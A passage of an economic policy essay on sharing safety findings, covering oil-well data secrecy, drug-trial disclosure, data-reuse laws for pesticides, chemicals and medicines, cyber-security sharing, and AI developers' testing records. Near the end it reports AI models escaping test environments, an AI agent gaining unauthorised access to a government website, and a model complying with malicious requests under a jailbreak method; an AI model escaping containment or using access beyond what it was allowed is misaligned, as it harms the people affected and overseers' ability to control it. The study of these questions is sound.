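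A company with a promising tract normally has no reason to delay drilling, because waiting only postpones the income. Oil and gas prices barely changed during most of the period, so companies weren't waiting for them to rise. If they waited anyway and then drilled just before the lease ran out, they were probably hoping to learn from their neighbours first.

That is roughly what happened. In areas where the government had sold more than 20 tracts at once, companies drilled 32% of the tracts in the first year. Of the tracts still undrilled at the start of each later year, they drilled 23% in the second year, 15% in the third, 17% in the fourth and 30% in the fifth. The rate fell at first because companies drilled the best tracts first. But the tracts left for the fifth year were the worst, so their quality can't explain the late rise.

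Hendricks and Porter use rough arithmetic to show why waiting was attractive. A drilled tract earned $3.65 million on average after drilling costs (in 1972 dollars), so a three-month delay cost about 1% of that, or $36,500. A well cost about $1.5 million and had an even chance of finding nothing worth extracting, so seeing a neighbour's result first could save about $750,000 on average. At these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the neighbour has more than a 5% chance of drilling in the next three months. But if each of two neighbours has only a 5% chance of drilling in each three-month period, there is a 15% chance that neither will have drilled by the last three months of the lease. They may then drill at the same time and learn nothing from each other.

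Companies with only a few neighbours may have coordinated better. In about 65% of the areas with ten or fewer tracts, drilling ended before the fifth year. This is weak evidence because these areas had only three tracts on average, so a late well was less likely anyway. Elsewhere, a joint drilling plan might have required companies to reveal how they interpreted their geological surveys and so lose an advantage in later auctions.

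Companies gave up 24% of the tracts without drilling, although they had typically paid millions of dollars for them. Some of these decisions were sensible, because a neighbour's dry well can show that a tract isn't worth drilling. The theory in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency* (Hendricks and Kovenock, 1989) predicts that companies will drill too much where they expect a large deposit and too little where they don't.

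### How long to keep well data secret

The closest measured case of mandated sharing with a delay comes from oil exploration in the British part of the North Sea. Companies there kept the data from each exploration well private for about five years, after which the government published it. Hodgson's working paper *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* (2024) uses drilling records from 1964 to 1990 to estimate the effects of a longer or shorter period of secrecy.

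The government licensed the seabed in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres. The chances of finding oil in two neighbouring blocks had a correlation of 0.47, but a well three blocks away was almost useless for predicting whether a block held oil. Differences between AI models have a similar effect to distance between blocks, because the reuse share falls as models become less alike.

Several patterns suggest that companies learned from one another's wells and delayed drilling to do so. They reacted to competitors' wells in the same way as to their own, but only 20% to 50% as strongly, and they reacted more once the data was public. They also drilled less after the government had licensed more of the nearby blocks to other companies. New neighbours don't change the geology, but they may soon drill wells that a company can learn from for free.

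Hodgson compares how companies reacted to their own wells and to competitors' wells, and estimates that they learned 64% of competitors' results before publication. Companies could trade data, employees and contractors could talk, and a successful well might look different from a dry one. The official secrecy period therefore only partly kept results from competitors.

Hodgson then simulates the industry under different assumptions. In the table, the surplus is the revenue of companies and government minus the costs of exploration and production, in billions of 2015 dollars and without discounting later years.

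| Simulation | Exploration wells | Blocks developed | Wells per developed block | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual rules | 1,554 | 33.7 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| Companies don't wait for others' results | 1,675 | 56.2 | 30.8 | 64.5 |
| Immediate sharing, behaviour unchanged | 1,574 | 39.3 | 42.1 | 52.3 |
| Immediate sharing, companies adjust | 1,557 | 36.9 | 44.7 | 39.8 |
| No sharing, behaviour unchanged | 1,540 | 26.5 | 63.9 | 30.2 |

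Waiting reduced the surplus more than poor information did. Without waiting, exploration would have happened about a year and a half earlier and the surplus would have been 52% higher. No policy could achieve this directly, because the simulation assumes that companies act as if their competitors will never drill again, yet still learn from the wells those competitors do drill. Immediate sharing would have raised the surplus by about 23% if companies had gone on drilling as before. But companies have more reason to wait when they expect everyone's results to be public, and in the fourth row this extra waiting eliminates the gain.

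Cutting the secrecy period for well results from five years to zero reduces the number of wells companies are willing to drill by about 2.5%, but the better information raises the number of developed blocks per well by 11.6%. A longer period makes companies more willing to drill, but they drill more of their wells in places that a competitor already knows to be poor.

Surplus doesn't rise or fall steadily as the delay before release gets longer. Of the five delays that Hodgson tries (0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 years), immediate release gives the highest surplus, 28% above the five-year rule when later income is discounted. But 7.5 years also does better than five. Beyond 7.5 years, the loss of efficiency outweighs the extra drilling.

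The 28% figure is hard to reconcile with the fourth row of the table. That row also describes immediate sharing among companies that adjust to it, but its discounted surplus is 12% below the level under the actual rules. Hodgson's estimates are therefore better evidence that sharing has both effects, slower exploration and greater efficiency, than of which effect is larger.

Companies could have sold their well data to one another before the five years were up. Hodgson suggests that they held back because the data could help them win later licences, and because buyers and sellers knew different things about its value. The five-year rule was a compromise with the major oil companies, which resisted any loss of control over their data.

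The comparison with AI is weakest on competition and harm. An oil company loses few sales when its neighbour finds oil, because both sell into a very large market. This means *r* in the earlier model is small for oil companies, but it may be large for leading AI developers. A poorly informed oil company mostly wastes its own money and the government's share of the revenue, whereas a poorly tested AI system can hurt other people.

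### When a competitor's drug fails

Drug trials resemble safety testing more closely than oil exploration does because they look for harm as well as benefit, and drug companies compete for the same patients. Phase II, the second of three stages of human trials, is usually the first major test of whether a drug works and is safe for people with the disease. About 16% of the drugs that enter Phase II are eventually approved.

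In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) used drug development records from 1997 to 2014 to examine whether companies abandoned phase II projects after a competitor dropped a related one. Krieger classified competing drugs by disease and by technology (the molecule in the body that a drug acts on and what the drug does to it).

| Competitor's failed project | Change in the rate at which companies drop their own |
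|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubles |
| Different disease, same technology | Rises 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

When a competitor's drug fails, it can suggest that the technology behind it is less promising, but it can also leave a company with less competition. If both drugs use the same technology, the company becomes more likely to give up on its own, especially if they also treat the same disease. If the technologies differ, the company becomes less likely to give up, but only if it has few other competitors. Companies with drugs in the final stage of trials react less to a competitor's failure, probably because they already have more evidence of their own.

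In 2018 the company Incyte announced the failure of a cancer drug that blocked an enzyme called IDO. NewLink Genetics then stopped a melanoma trial of its own IDO drug and cited the failure of Incyte's drug. Bristol-Myers Squibb stopped three trials of another IDO drug, which it had acquired in a $1.25 billion takeover.

Two similar drugs could also fail independently for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger tests for this by concentrating on projects less likely to have failed anyway, and concludes that such shared failures don't explain the results. A rough calculation suggests that if companies hadn't learned from each other, they would have spent 3.7% more time running phase II trials, at a cost of more than $2 billion.

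Stopping a drug trial differs from skipping a safety test because the company also gives up the product, so nobody takes an untested drug. Sharing bad results can also spare volunteers from trials of a treatment that probably won't work. An AI developer that reads about a rival's failure can also drop its plan or look for the same fault, but unless the law requires a test, it can release its system without doing either.

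The most original projects may produce the knowledge that helps competitors most. *Evaluation and Learning in R&D Investment* (Frankel, Krieger and colleagues, 2025) finds that novel drug candidates are more likely than incremental ones to inspire later successful drugs. This finding fits the earlier prediction that firms will do too little exploratory safety research.

### What compulsory reporting changed

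The companies in Krieger's study learned about failures largely from press releases and other company documents. In 2007 the US Congress required companies to publish detailed results of certain clinical trials. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) finds that after the law passed, companies suspended more of their ongoing drug projects and started fewer new ones. To separate the law's effect from other changes, the study compares companies that had different amounts of information beforehand. It attributes the response mainly to learning from competitors' failures, and finds a stronger response where money was tight.

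Fewer projects could mean less waste or less useful research, and a count of projects doesn't show which. The law's clear effect is also a little surprising, because most companies and other trial sponsors didn't obey it at first. According to UCLA Anderson Review, a 2012 study found that only about 22% of trials completed in 2009 had reported results as required. Of 4,700 trials in a 2020 study, fewer than half had reported on time and 31.6% had not reported at all. The article also describes research suggesting that companies often withhold results for competitive reasons.

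*Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, compares phase II trials before and after a 2017 federal rule that widened and clarified the duty to report.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| All results reported within 24 months | 68% | 78% |
| Successful trials reported | 85% | 92% |
| Unsuccessful trials reported | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
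| Phase I trials followed by another trial within a year | Nearly 70% | Below 50% |

Companies had been more likely to withhold failures than successes, and the rule narrowed the gap. Competitors often most want to know about failures, because failures show which projects to avoid. Work also slowed down. Two years after starting, cancer trials had about eight active sites (hospitals or clinics treating patients) before the rule and fewer than four afterwards.

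The slowdown alone doesn't prove that companies were waiting for one another, because costs or trial methods might have changed at the same time, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Their better evidence is that companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported results. This happened only from 2017 onwards, when companies had more reason to expect those results to appear.

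This finding seems to conflict with Krieger's description of drug development as a race in which companies have very little incentive to wait. The difference may be due to Krieger's data ending in 2014, when a company that waited for a competitor's full results might never have seen them. A stronger duty to report makes waiting more worthwhile. This can be true even when a company would learn nothing about its own drug from the results, because it may want to know whether a competitor has already won the market before it pays for a trial.

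A leader's fear of helping its rivals could cause some of the same delay. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have limited the number of trial sites to keep knowledge from spreading. If so, part of the slowdown comes from the leader's response to losing business, the effect that *r* stands for in the earlier model, rather than from free-riding by followers. The data on trial sites can't distinguish between these two causes.

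Publication can help people outside the industry find dangers as well. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results* reports that after the 2007 law, the US drug regulator received more complaints about side effects and faults in the affected companies' products, and those companies recalled more drugs and medical devices. Doctors and patients who know what a trial found are more likely to recognise a side effect and report it, so the increase probably doesn't mean that the products had become more dangerous. For safety, better detection could matter more than the pace of new trials, but the number of complaints and recalls doesn't measure how much harm the law prevented.

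### Waiting to test without waiting to sell

In both industries, firms react to rivals' results, and the timing of publication matters. North Sea companies responded more to a competitor's well once its data was public, and drug companies held back when they expected rivals' results soon. A law that requires AI developers to share safety findings can therefore change what later developers do before any findings are shared under it.

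In both industries, however, a firm that delays its test also delays its product. An oil company can't produce oil that it hasn't found, and a drug company that puts off its trial has nothing to sell in the meantime. (Makers of generic drugs are an exception, because the law lets them rely on the original company's trials.) Waiting costs the firm money, which limits how long it will wait. The main harm to the public is that useful oil or medicine arrives later.

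An AI developer that can legally release an untested system doesn't face this limit, because it can sell the system while it waits for the leader's findings. A safety floor would make its position more like a drug company's. Followers might then respond to mandated sharing by releasing later, which is a much smaller problem than releasing unsafe systems.

The best delay before publication will also differ for AI. Five years of secrecy made some sense for oil fields, which stay where they are, but AI developers often replace their models within months. A finding released after five years would mostly describe systems no longer on sale. Keeping a danger secret is also more harmful than keeping an empty seabed secret, because people may be using systems with the same fault. If a delay is needed to protect the leader's reward for testing, it is easier to justify for an expensive test method than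 for a failure that could already be hurting people.

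## Laws that let later firms use the first firm's safety data

Makers of pesticides, industrial chemicals and medicines usually can't legally sell a product until they have given the authorities evidence about its safety. That evidence can cost millions to produce, and a second firm that wants to sell the same substance would learn little by producing it again. Several laws therefore let the second firm rely on the first firm's tests, usually after a wait, a payment or both. These laws set a safety floor but let followers meet it with reused findings. In some industries, followers also pay the leader, like *f* in the earlier model.

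### Pesticides in the United States

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) requires a company to register a pesticide with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before selling it. In "me too" registrations, later applicants relied on data that the first company had submitted, as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor recounts in *Thomas v. Union Carbide*. Congress introduced compensation for this use of data in 1972 and created the present system in 1978.

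For a new active ingredient, nobody else can use the first company's data without its written permission until ten years after registration. The EPA can add up to three years if the first company tests the product for minor uses, such as crops grown on little land. After that, a later applicant can cite the data without permission if it has first offered to pay. Its duty to pay ends 15 years after the first company submitted the data.

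The period when rivals need permission starts at registration, while the period when they must offer to pay starts when the study is submitted. Suppose a company submits its studies in 2027 and the EPA registers the product in 2029. Rivals need permission to use the studies until 2039, can use them without permission until 2042 if they offer to pay, and can use them for free after that. If the company submits another study in 2035 to defend its existing registration, rivals can use it without permission under the exception for "defensive data" in OpenJurist's *7 USC 136a*, but they must offer to pay for it until 2050.

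A follower using the "me too" route must show that its product is identical or substantially similar to a registered one, or that any differences don't significantly increase the risk. The EPA can register the product before the companies agree on a price for the data, so bargaining doesn't have to delay sales. If they haven't agreed 90 days after the follower's offer to pay, either can request binding arbitration. A follower that ignores its obligations can lose its registration, according to the EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual Chapter 10* (2021).

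The chemical company Monsanto argued that this system took its property without fair payment. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that this depended on when the company had submitted its data. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after 1978, because it knew by then that rivals might use them. But the law had promised to protect trade secrets between 1972 and 1978, so using data from that period for a rival could count as taking property, and the government might owe Monsanto money if arbitration didn't cover the loss. In 1985 the Court also upheld the use of binding arbitration, in an opinion by Justice O'Connor.

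Under these decisions, an American government has more freedom to require sharing as a condition of future permits than to share findings that companies submitted under a promise of secrecy.

### What a follower owes

Congress gave the arbitrators no formula for setting the price. They can divide the cost of the tests or base the price on what using the tests was worth to the later firm, and this choice can change the price many times over.

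In 1983, arbitrators considered what PPG owed Stauffer for using Stauffer's data, which had let PPG enter the market five years earlier than if it had run its own tests. According to *Determining Compensation for ...*, an article in a Columbia University law journal, the arbitrators valued this head start at about $14 million. They awarded Stauffer half of its direct testing cost ($1,465,000) plus a royalty on sales. PPG challenged the award in *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, arguing that it should pay only a share of the actual cost.

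In 2001, another panel used a cost-based method and ordered Griffin to pay Cheminova $13,264,090 plus interest. It counted only the studies that Griffin had relied on, adjusted their cost for inflation and divided it almost equally between the companies. The panel reasoned that the companies should pay according to their opportunity to sell the product.

Sharing the cost repays part of what the leader spent, but doesn't replace the business it loses to the follower. A price based on the follower's gain can also cover some of that loss, but is harder to predict and may discourage the follower from entering the market. Winning an arbitration award doesn't guarantee payment, and JD Supra's *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award* reports that companies increasingly ask courts to help them collect. In the case it describes, the court confirmed the full award because nobody had alleged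 fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct.

### Chemicals in the European Union

The EU's 2006 chemicals regulation, REACH, gives the first company no period of exclusive use of its safety data. Companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency, and those registering the same substance must do so jointly. One company, the lead registrant, submits the shared safety data for everyone. A company can submit some of its own data separately if sharing would cost too much or reveal business secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies.

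REACH treats animal tests more strictly than other tests. A newcomer must ask for any existing study on vertebrate animals instead of repeating it, and the owner must share it. If the newcomer makes every effort to agree on terms but fails, ECHA can let it use the study without the owner's consent. Unlike the arbitrators under FIFRA, ECHA doesn't set the price, but the owner can then claim a share of the cost in a national court. Twelve years after a company submits a study, others can use it to register without paying the owner.

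The companies must divide costs in a fair, transparent and non-discriminatory way. If they can't agree how, they pay equal shares, but no company has to pay for information that its own registration doesn't require. For example, a company importing a few tonnes doesn't have to help pay for studies that the law requires only from large producers.

In the preamble to a 2016 regulation, the European Commission admitted that data sharing under these rules had fallen short of expectations after the first two registration deadlines, especially for small firms. A small firm joining late had little bargaining power against a lead registrant that already had the data. The regulation made companies itemise their costs, separate the cost of data from the cost of administration, and agree in advance how to refund earlier members when new ones joined. The EU had already cut the agency's fees for small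 and medium-sized firms by 35% to 95%, but this didn't lower what other companies charged them for data.

Under joint registration, one weak study can also affect every company that relies on it. ECHA checks that each registration is complete but examines the quality of only some. The Commission's 2018 review of REACH found that registrations lacking required information were a major problem. The EU later raised the minimum share of registrations that ECHA must examine in each tonnage band from 5% to 20%.

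### Medicines

A company that develops a new medicine has to pay for trials on patients. A generic company can rely on those trials if its copy has the same active ingredient and the body absorbs it in much the same way. In the usual test, a few dozen volunteers take both products, and the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' absorption must lie between 80% and 125%. The generic company pays the original developer nothing for its data but has to wait before relying on it.

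The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *How can I better understand patents and exclusivity* lists several waiting periods in American law. A medicine with a new active ingredient gets five years, during which generic companies generally can't apply for approval. New clinical studies of an existing medicine can qualify it for three years, during which the FDA can't approve generic applications that rely on the new information. Medicines for rare diseases get seven years, and approved programmes of studies in children add six months to existing protection. Biologics, which are medicines made from living organisms or their products, get 12 years, according to FTLOScience's *Calculating patent protection market exclusivity* (2022).

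Companies earn some of this protection only by paying for new tests. According to the FDA's *Small business assistance frequently asked questions new drug product exclusivity*, collecting published studies doesn't qualify, and neither does buying finished test results without exclusive rights to them. *FDA drafts guidance explaining 3-year clinical investigation exclusivity for new drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency published draft guidance in March 2026 on which clinical studies qualify a drug for three years of protection.

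Congress narrowed the seven-year rule in February 2026. A court had read the old wording as protecting a medicine from competition across the whole rare disease. Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) explains that the protection now covers only the approved use within that disease. The regulator can therefore approve a competitor for a different group of patients without waiting seven years. Spencer Fane's *Congress Extends Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program Through 2029* reports that the same law introduced formulation-transparency requirements, which should help generic companies find out how a proposed copy differs from the original.

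The EU is also changing its rules. At present, competitors can't rely on a new medicine's trial data for eight years, and they can't sell a generic version for two years after that. A valuable new use can add another year. Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026) explains that the reform keeps the eight years of data protection but cuts the standard period of market protection to one year. Companies can earn another year by meeting an unmet medical need, or by satisfying conditions that include comparative trials and an early application in the EU. A new use can still add a year, so the usual maximum remains eleven years. A voucher for developing an important antibiotic can raise it to twelve.

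The EU published its pharmaceutical reform on 3 December 2026. It enters into force on 23 December, but most of it will apply only from December 2028, according to Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU Pharma Package* (2026) notes that the existing rules on data and market protection continue until then.

### How the rules compare

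| | US pesticides | EU chemicals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the tests | The leader first; the follower owes compensation after the exclusive period | Registrants share the cost | The leader; generic companies pay nothing towards its trials |
| How long the leader is protected | 10 years of exclusive use from registration; compensation until 15 years after submission | No exclusive period; cost-sharing for 12 years after submission | US: usually 5 years for a new active ingredient, 12 for a biologic. EU: 8 years for data plus 2 for sales, with the second period falling to 1 under the reform |
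| What the follower must show | Product identical or substantially similar, or no significant increase in risk | Same substance | Same active ingredient and similar absorption |
| Who checks | EPA, before registration | Companies compare substances; ECHA examines a share of registrations | Medicines regulators, before sale |

In all three industries, the law lets later firms skip tests only if the first firm's results apply to their products. This is easier to show for a chemical than for an AI model, because a laboratory can identify a substance and measure its purity.

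A law can also require approval only from the first company. In its brief in the Monsanto case, the Justice Department described American rules for food and colour additives that worked this way. The public could see all of the first company's safety data, and competitors could sell copies of an approved product without seeking approval themselves. Such rules avoid the most repeated testing, but they rely on the first approval being right and don't pay the company that obtained it for its data.

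### Does protection lead to more testing?

Regulators require a minimum set of studies for each new product. A company that expects little reward can't launch with fewer studies, but it can decide not to develop the product. The effect of protection on testing is therefore easiest to see in optional studies, such as those of new uses or of how medicines affect children.

The American six-month reward for studies in children is the clearest example. Companies had often sold medicines for years without testing them on children, even though children were taking them. Congress introduced the reward in 1997, and in 2001 the FDA reported that it had done more to produce clinical studies in children than any earlier regulation or law. The FDA was judging a programme it ran, but the timing and the direct link between study and reward make its claim credible.

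The reward was often much larger than the cost of the studies. Li, Eisenstein and colleagues (2007) examined nine medicines in *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* and found that companies' net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. Six more months without generic competition are worth most for the best-selling medicines, which aren't necessarily the ones that most need testing in children.

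The evidence for medicines in general is less direct. *Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) found that trials for rare diseases increased after a 1983 American law gave companies seven years of protection. But the same law introduced tax credits for trials, so the increase doesn't show the effect of protection alone. Goldman, Lakdawalla and colleagues (2011) simulated extending data protection for conventional medicines from five years to twelve and predicted more than 200 additional approvals over four decades. That prediction depends on the simulation's assumption about how strongly companies respond to higher expected profits.

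These results support paying for tests that companies would otherwise skip, but they don't show how much protection is enough. The reward for studies in children also suggests that legislators should link payment to a specific test, because a longer monopoly on the whole product can cost far more than the test.

### Delay and repeated tests

The main objection to exclusivity is that it delays competition and leads companies to repeat tests that have already answered the question. A rival usually has to wait, buy permission to use the first firm's data, or produce its own. Patients and farmers pay higher prices while a rival waits. If it repeats a drug trial instead, some patients may receive a placebo or a worse treatment to confirm what another company already knows.

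Defenders of exclusivity reply that the first company might never have run the tests if a competitor could use the results immediately. A European industry group, whose members profit from longer protection, says in Fierce Pharma's *European legislators reach agreement on sweeping overhaul to pharma policies* that even the new EU protection is too weak to attract enough research. Patents also delay competition, often for longer than data protection does, so shortening data protection won't always bring generics to market sooner.

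The defence justifies rewarding the first company, but not necessarily with a ban on reuse. Compensation can reward testing without delaying competition or requiring repeat tests. However, somebody has to set the price, and the difference between $1.5 million and $14 million in the PPG case shows how hard that can be. An exclusive period avoids this calculation, but it may give the first company far more or less than the tests cost.

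Legislators can reduce the harm from exclusivity by separating the right to read a finding from the right to use it for approval. FIFRA lets the EPA publish some safety data while restricting their use by later applicants, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Company* (1984). Doctors, workers and competitors can then learn about a danger without the first firm losing all its protection.

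An AI law could use the same separation. It would require developers to publish warnings immediately, but a follower would pay only if it counted the leader's tests towards its own safety floor.

### Cyber-security sharing without payment

Companies also share information about computer attacks, often without payment. In 1998 the US government began encouraging industries to set up information sharing and analysis centres, where members can exchange details of weaknesses, attacks and defences. Two well-known models of such sharing predict different effects on security spending.

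*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) concludes that companies spend less on security when they share information. Each company in the model spends money to reduce its expected loss from a breach, and another company's information provides part of the same protection. Security can still improve, because companies need to spend less to reach a given level. Similarly, in the earlier illustration of testing, both firms tested less but had the same risk as before when half of each firm's testing counted for the other.

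Companies in this model also have a reason to break a sharing agreement, because each would like to receive information while withholding its own. If they all do this, the benefits disappear and security spending is too low. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn therefore argue that sharing needs some additional incentive. A legal duty could provide one, though it would be hard to enforce if regulators couldn't tell what a company knew.

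Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, find instead that information sharing and spending on security increase together. In their model, companies sell competing products to customers who care about security. Better security raises demand and reduces the pressure to cut prices, so sharing information can make further investment more profitable. However, shared information about a breach may leak and damage the company's reputation.

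The difference comes from what security is worth in each model. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn treat the loss from a breach as given, so information from others replaces some of a company's own security work. Gal-Or and Ghose let sharing and investment affect sales and prices, so information from others can increase the return on that work.

The earlier formula for the follower's testing, ln *L* − *s*·*x*₁, shows roughly how large the second effect must be. If shared findings replace half a unit of testing, the follower will test more only if sharing also raises what it stands to lose from a failure by more than 65%. Such a rise is plausible if customers choose products by their security and leave after a breach, but much less likely for dangers that customers can't see or that mostly affect other people.

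Gal-Or and Ghose also find that sharing is more valuable when companies sell closer substitutes, despite the concern that a leader loses more business by helping a close rival. In their model, better security can increase demand for both products and let both companies charge more. But a leading AI developer whose safety record is its main advantage over rivals could still lose by sharing, even if sharing made customers trust the industry more.

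## What AI developers test and share in practice

Unlike makers of pesticides and medicines, AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to test and what to publish. Their documents therefore show roughly what leaders and followers do when the law requires little of them.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded them. The three highest-scoring companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have also usually been the first to release the most capable models. The other six can serve as examples of later developers, although any of them might lead on a particular kind of system.

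The last two columns of the table use the Index's records on each company's main model. One shows how many of five dangers the company reported testing for: biological and chemical weapons, cyber-attacks, automated AI research, scheming against its developers, and manipulating people. The other shows how many outside organisations it named as pre-release testers.

| Company and model | Overall grade (score) | Grade for risk assessment | Dangers tested for | Outside testers named |
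|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | C+ (2.66) | C+ | 5 | 1 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | C (2.28) | C+ | 4 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C (2.01) | C+ | 5 | 3 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ (1.32) | D+ | 4 | 8 |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | D- (0.88) | F | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | D- (0.87) | F | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | F (0.65) | D- | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F (0.47) | F | 0 | 0 |
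| Mistral, Large 3 | F (0.33) | F | 0 | 0 |

Followers differ from one another at least as much as they differ from the leaders. Meta reported tests for as many dangers as OpenAI and named more outside testers than any leader. It also says outsiders finished testing Muse Spark before its staff began using the model widely, whereas OpenAI's outside tests ended only after broad internal use. By contrast, four companies reported no tests for any of the five dangers.

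The counts are a poor measure of how thorough the tests were. Anthropic named only the UK AI Security Institute, but gave it an unreleased version of the model and full access to the model's written reasoning. xAI tested for four dangers, but mostly with a few standard question sets. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also gave their models tools and extra computing time to draw out abilities that simple questions might miss.

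### What the companies already reuse

Test methods pass easily between developers. Anthropic, Meta and xAI all used Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and OpenAI and Meta both used MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning skills. Google took its main test of AI research ability from METR, a non-profit evaluator.

A later developer can also run the same test as a leading developer without using it to assess danger. Z.ai reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds weaknesses in real software. Anthropic used CyberGym in its assessment of cyber risk, while Z.ai presented its score only as a measure of ability.

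Outside testers can carry methods from one company to the next. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, tested the OpenAI, Google and Meta models in the table. Irregular, a security firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, each worked for both OpenAI and Meta. A contract may stop a tester from revealing one client's results, but the tester can still apply its experience to the next client's model.

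Leaders also rely on tests of their own earlier models. In a human uplift trial, some volunteers attempt a dangerous task with an AI system's help and others attempt it without. None of the nine companies reported such a trial for the model in the table. Anthropic had run two for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6. Google's earlier evidence came from a laboratory trial that the Frontier Model Forum coordinated and helped to pay for, and that included Gemini 2.5 Pro. Skipping a new trial may be sensible, but only if the new model is not much more capable than the one tested. A follower that relies on a leader's trial must also judge how its model compares with the one tested, which is harder because the tested model belongs to another company.

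### How far to trust the grades

The Index relies mainly on public documents, so it can't distinguish a company that didn't test from one that tested and published nothing. It also used a company questionnaire to fill some of the gaps, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't return it. Those four and Z.ai, which scored almost the same as Alibaba Cloud, have the lowest scores.

Chinese companies may be especially hard to judge this way. Chinese rules require security assessments before some AI services launch, but no binding national rule defines how to assess the most extreme dangers. A company could therefore have tested its model for the regulator without publishing anything that counts in the table.

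The grades also reflect the institute's own priorities. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. As eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. Within months of the June cut-off, all three top companies had admitted that their models had escaped from test environments.

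Outsiders can avoid some of these problems by testing the models themselves, which is easiest when the weights are public. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safety training, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI belongs to a government that treats China as a rival, and DeepSeek has since replaced that model. But the newer DeepSeek V4 also did badly, in the fraud scenario described earlier. These results are evidence that DeepSeek's models are less safe, but they don't show how much testing DeepSeek did or why.

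### How soon findings arrive

A leader's finding can change a follower's tests before release only if the follower learns of it in time. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. With that gap, a follower that learns of a danger from the documents published with a leader's model has about three months to test its own model before release.

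Some findings take months to become public. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website that publishes health-insurance statistics. The country's prime minister disclosed this on 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). A developer three months behind OpenAI could have released a similar agent by then. It could still have repaired the agent afterwards, but if it had released the weights, it could not have recalled the copies other people had downloaded.

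A short lag between the leading developer and a follower therefore strengthens the case for reporting dangerous failures quickly. It also makes free-riding harder, because the follower has to plan many of its tests before it can see the leader's results.

### Lower standards when a rival moves first

Several companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they promise to apply as their models become more capable. Some frameworks allow weaker safeguards if a rival is less careful. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the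 rival's.

The Index's reviewers describe the same tendency at other developers. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. Google DeepMind removed the pause commitments that earlier versions of its framework contained, and Meta weakened its own. One reviewer concluded that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

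There is a reasonable argument for such clauses when the danger is misuse. Suppose two companies each have a model, and attackers would do $80 million of damage if one model were unprotected and $100 million if both were. A safeguard costs each company $30 million. If its rival has protected its model, a company's safeguard prevents $80 million of damage, far more than it costs. If the rival hasn't, the safeguard prevents only $20 million, because attackers can use the rival's model instead.

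But the rival can reason the same way. Both companies then leave their models unprotected, although two safeguards costing $60 million would have prevented $100 million of damage. A clause that looks sensible for one company can produce a bad result when everyone adopts it, even if every company bears the full social cost of its decisions. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the rival would limit the decline in protection, but would not stop it if each company lowered its standards in turn.

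The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a company's agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the damage is just as great even if a rival's agent could have done the same. The argument also does not justify skipping tests, because a company has to test its model to know whether it is comparable with the rival's.

These clauses explicitly allow a follower to do less, but they may also affect leaders. A company only slightly ahead has the most to lose by pausing, as in the close races that Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the result as a voluntary system that began to weaken before governments had replaced it with anything lasting.

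### Sharing before the 2026 incidents

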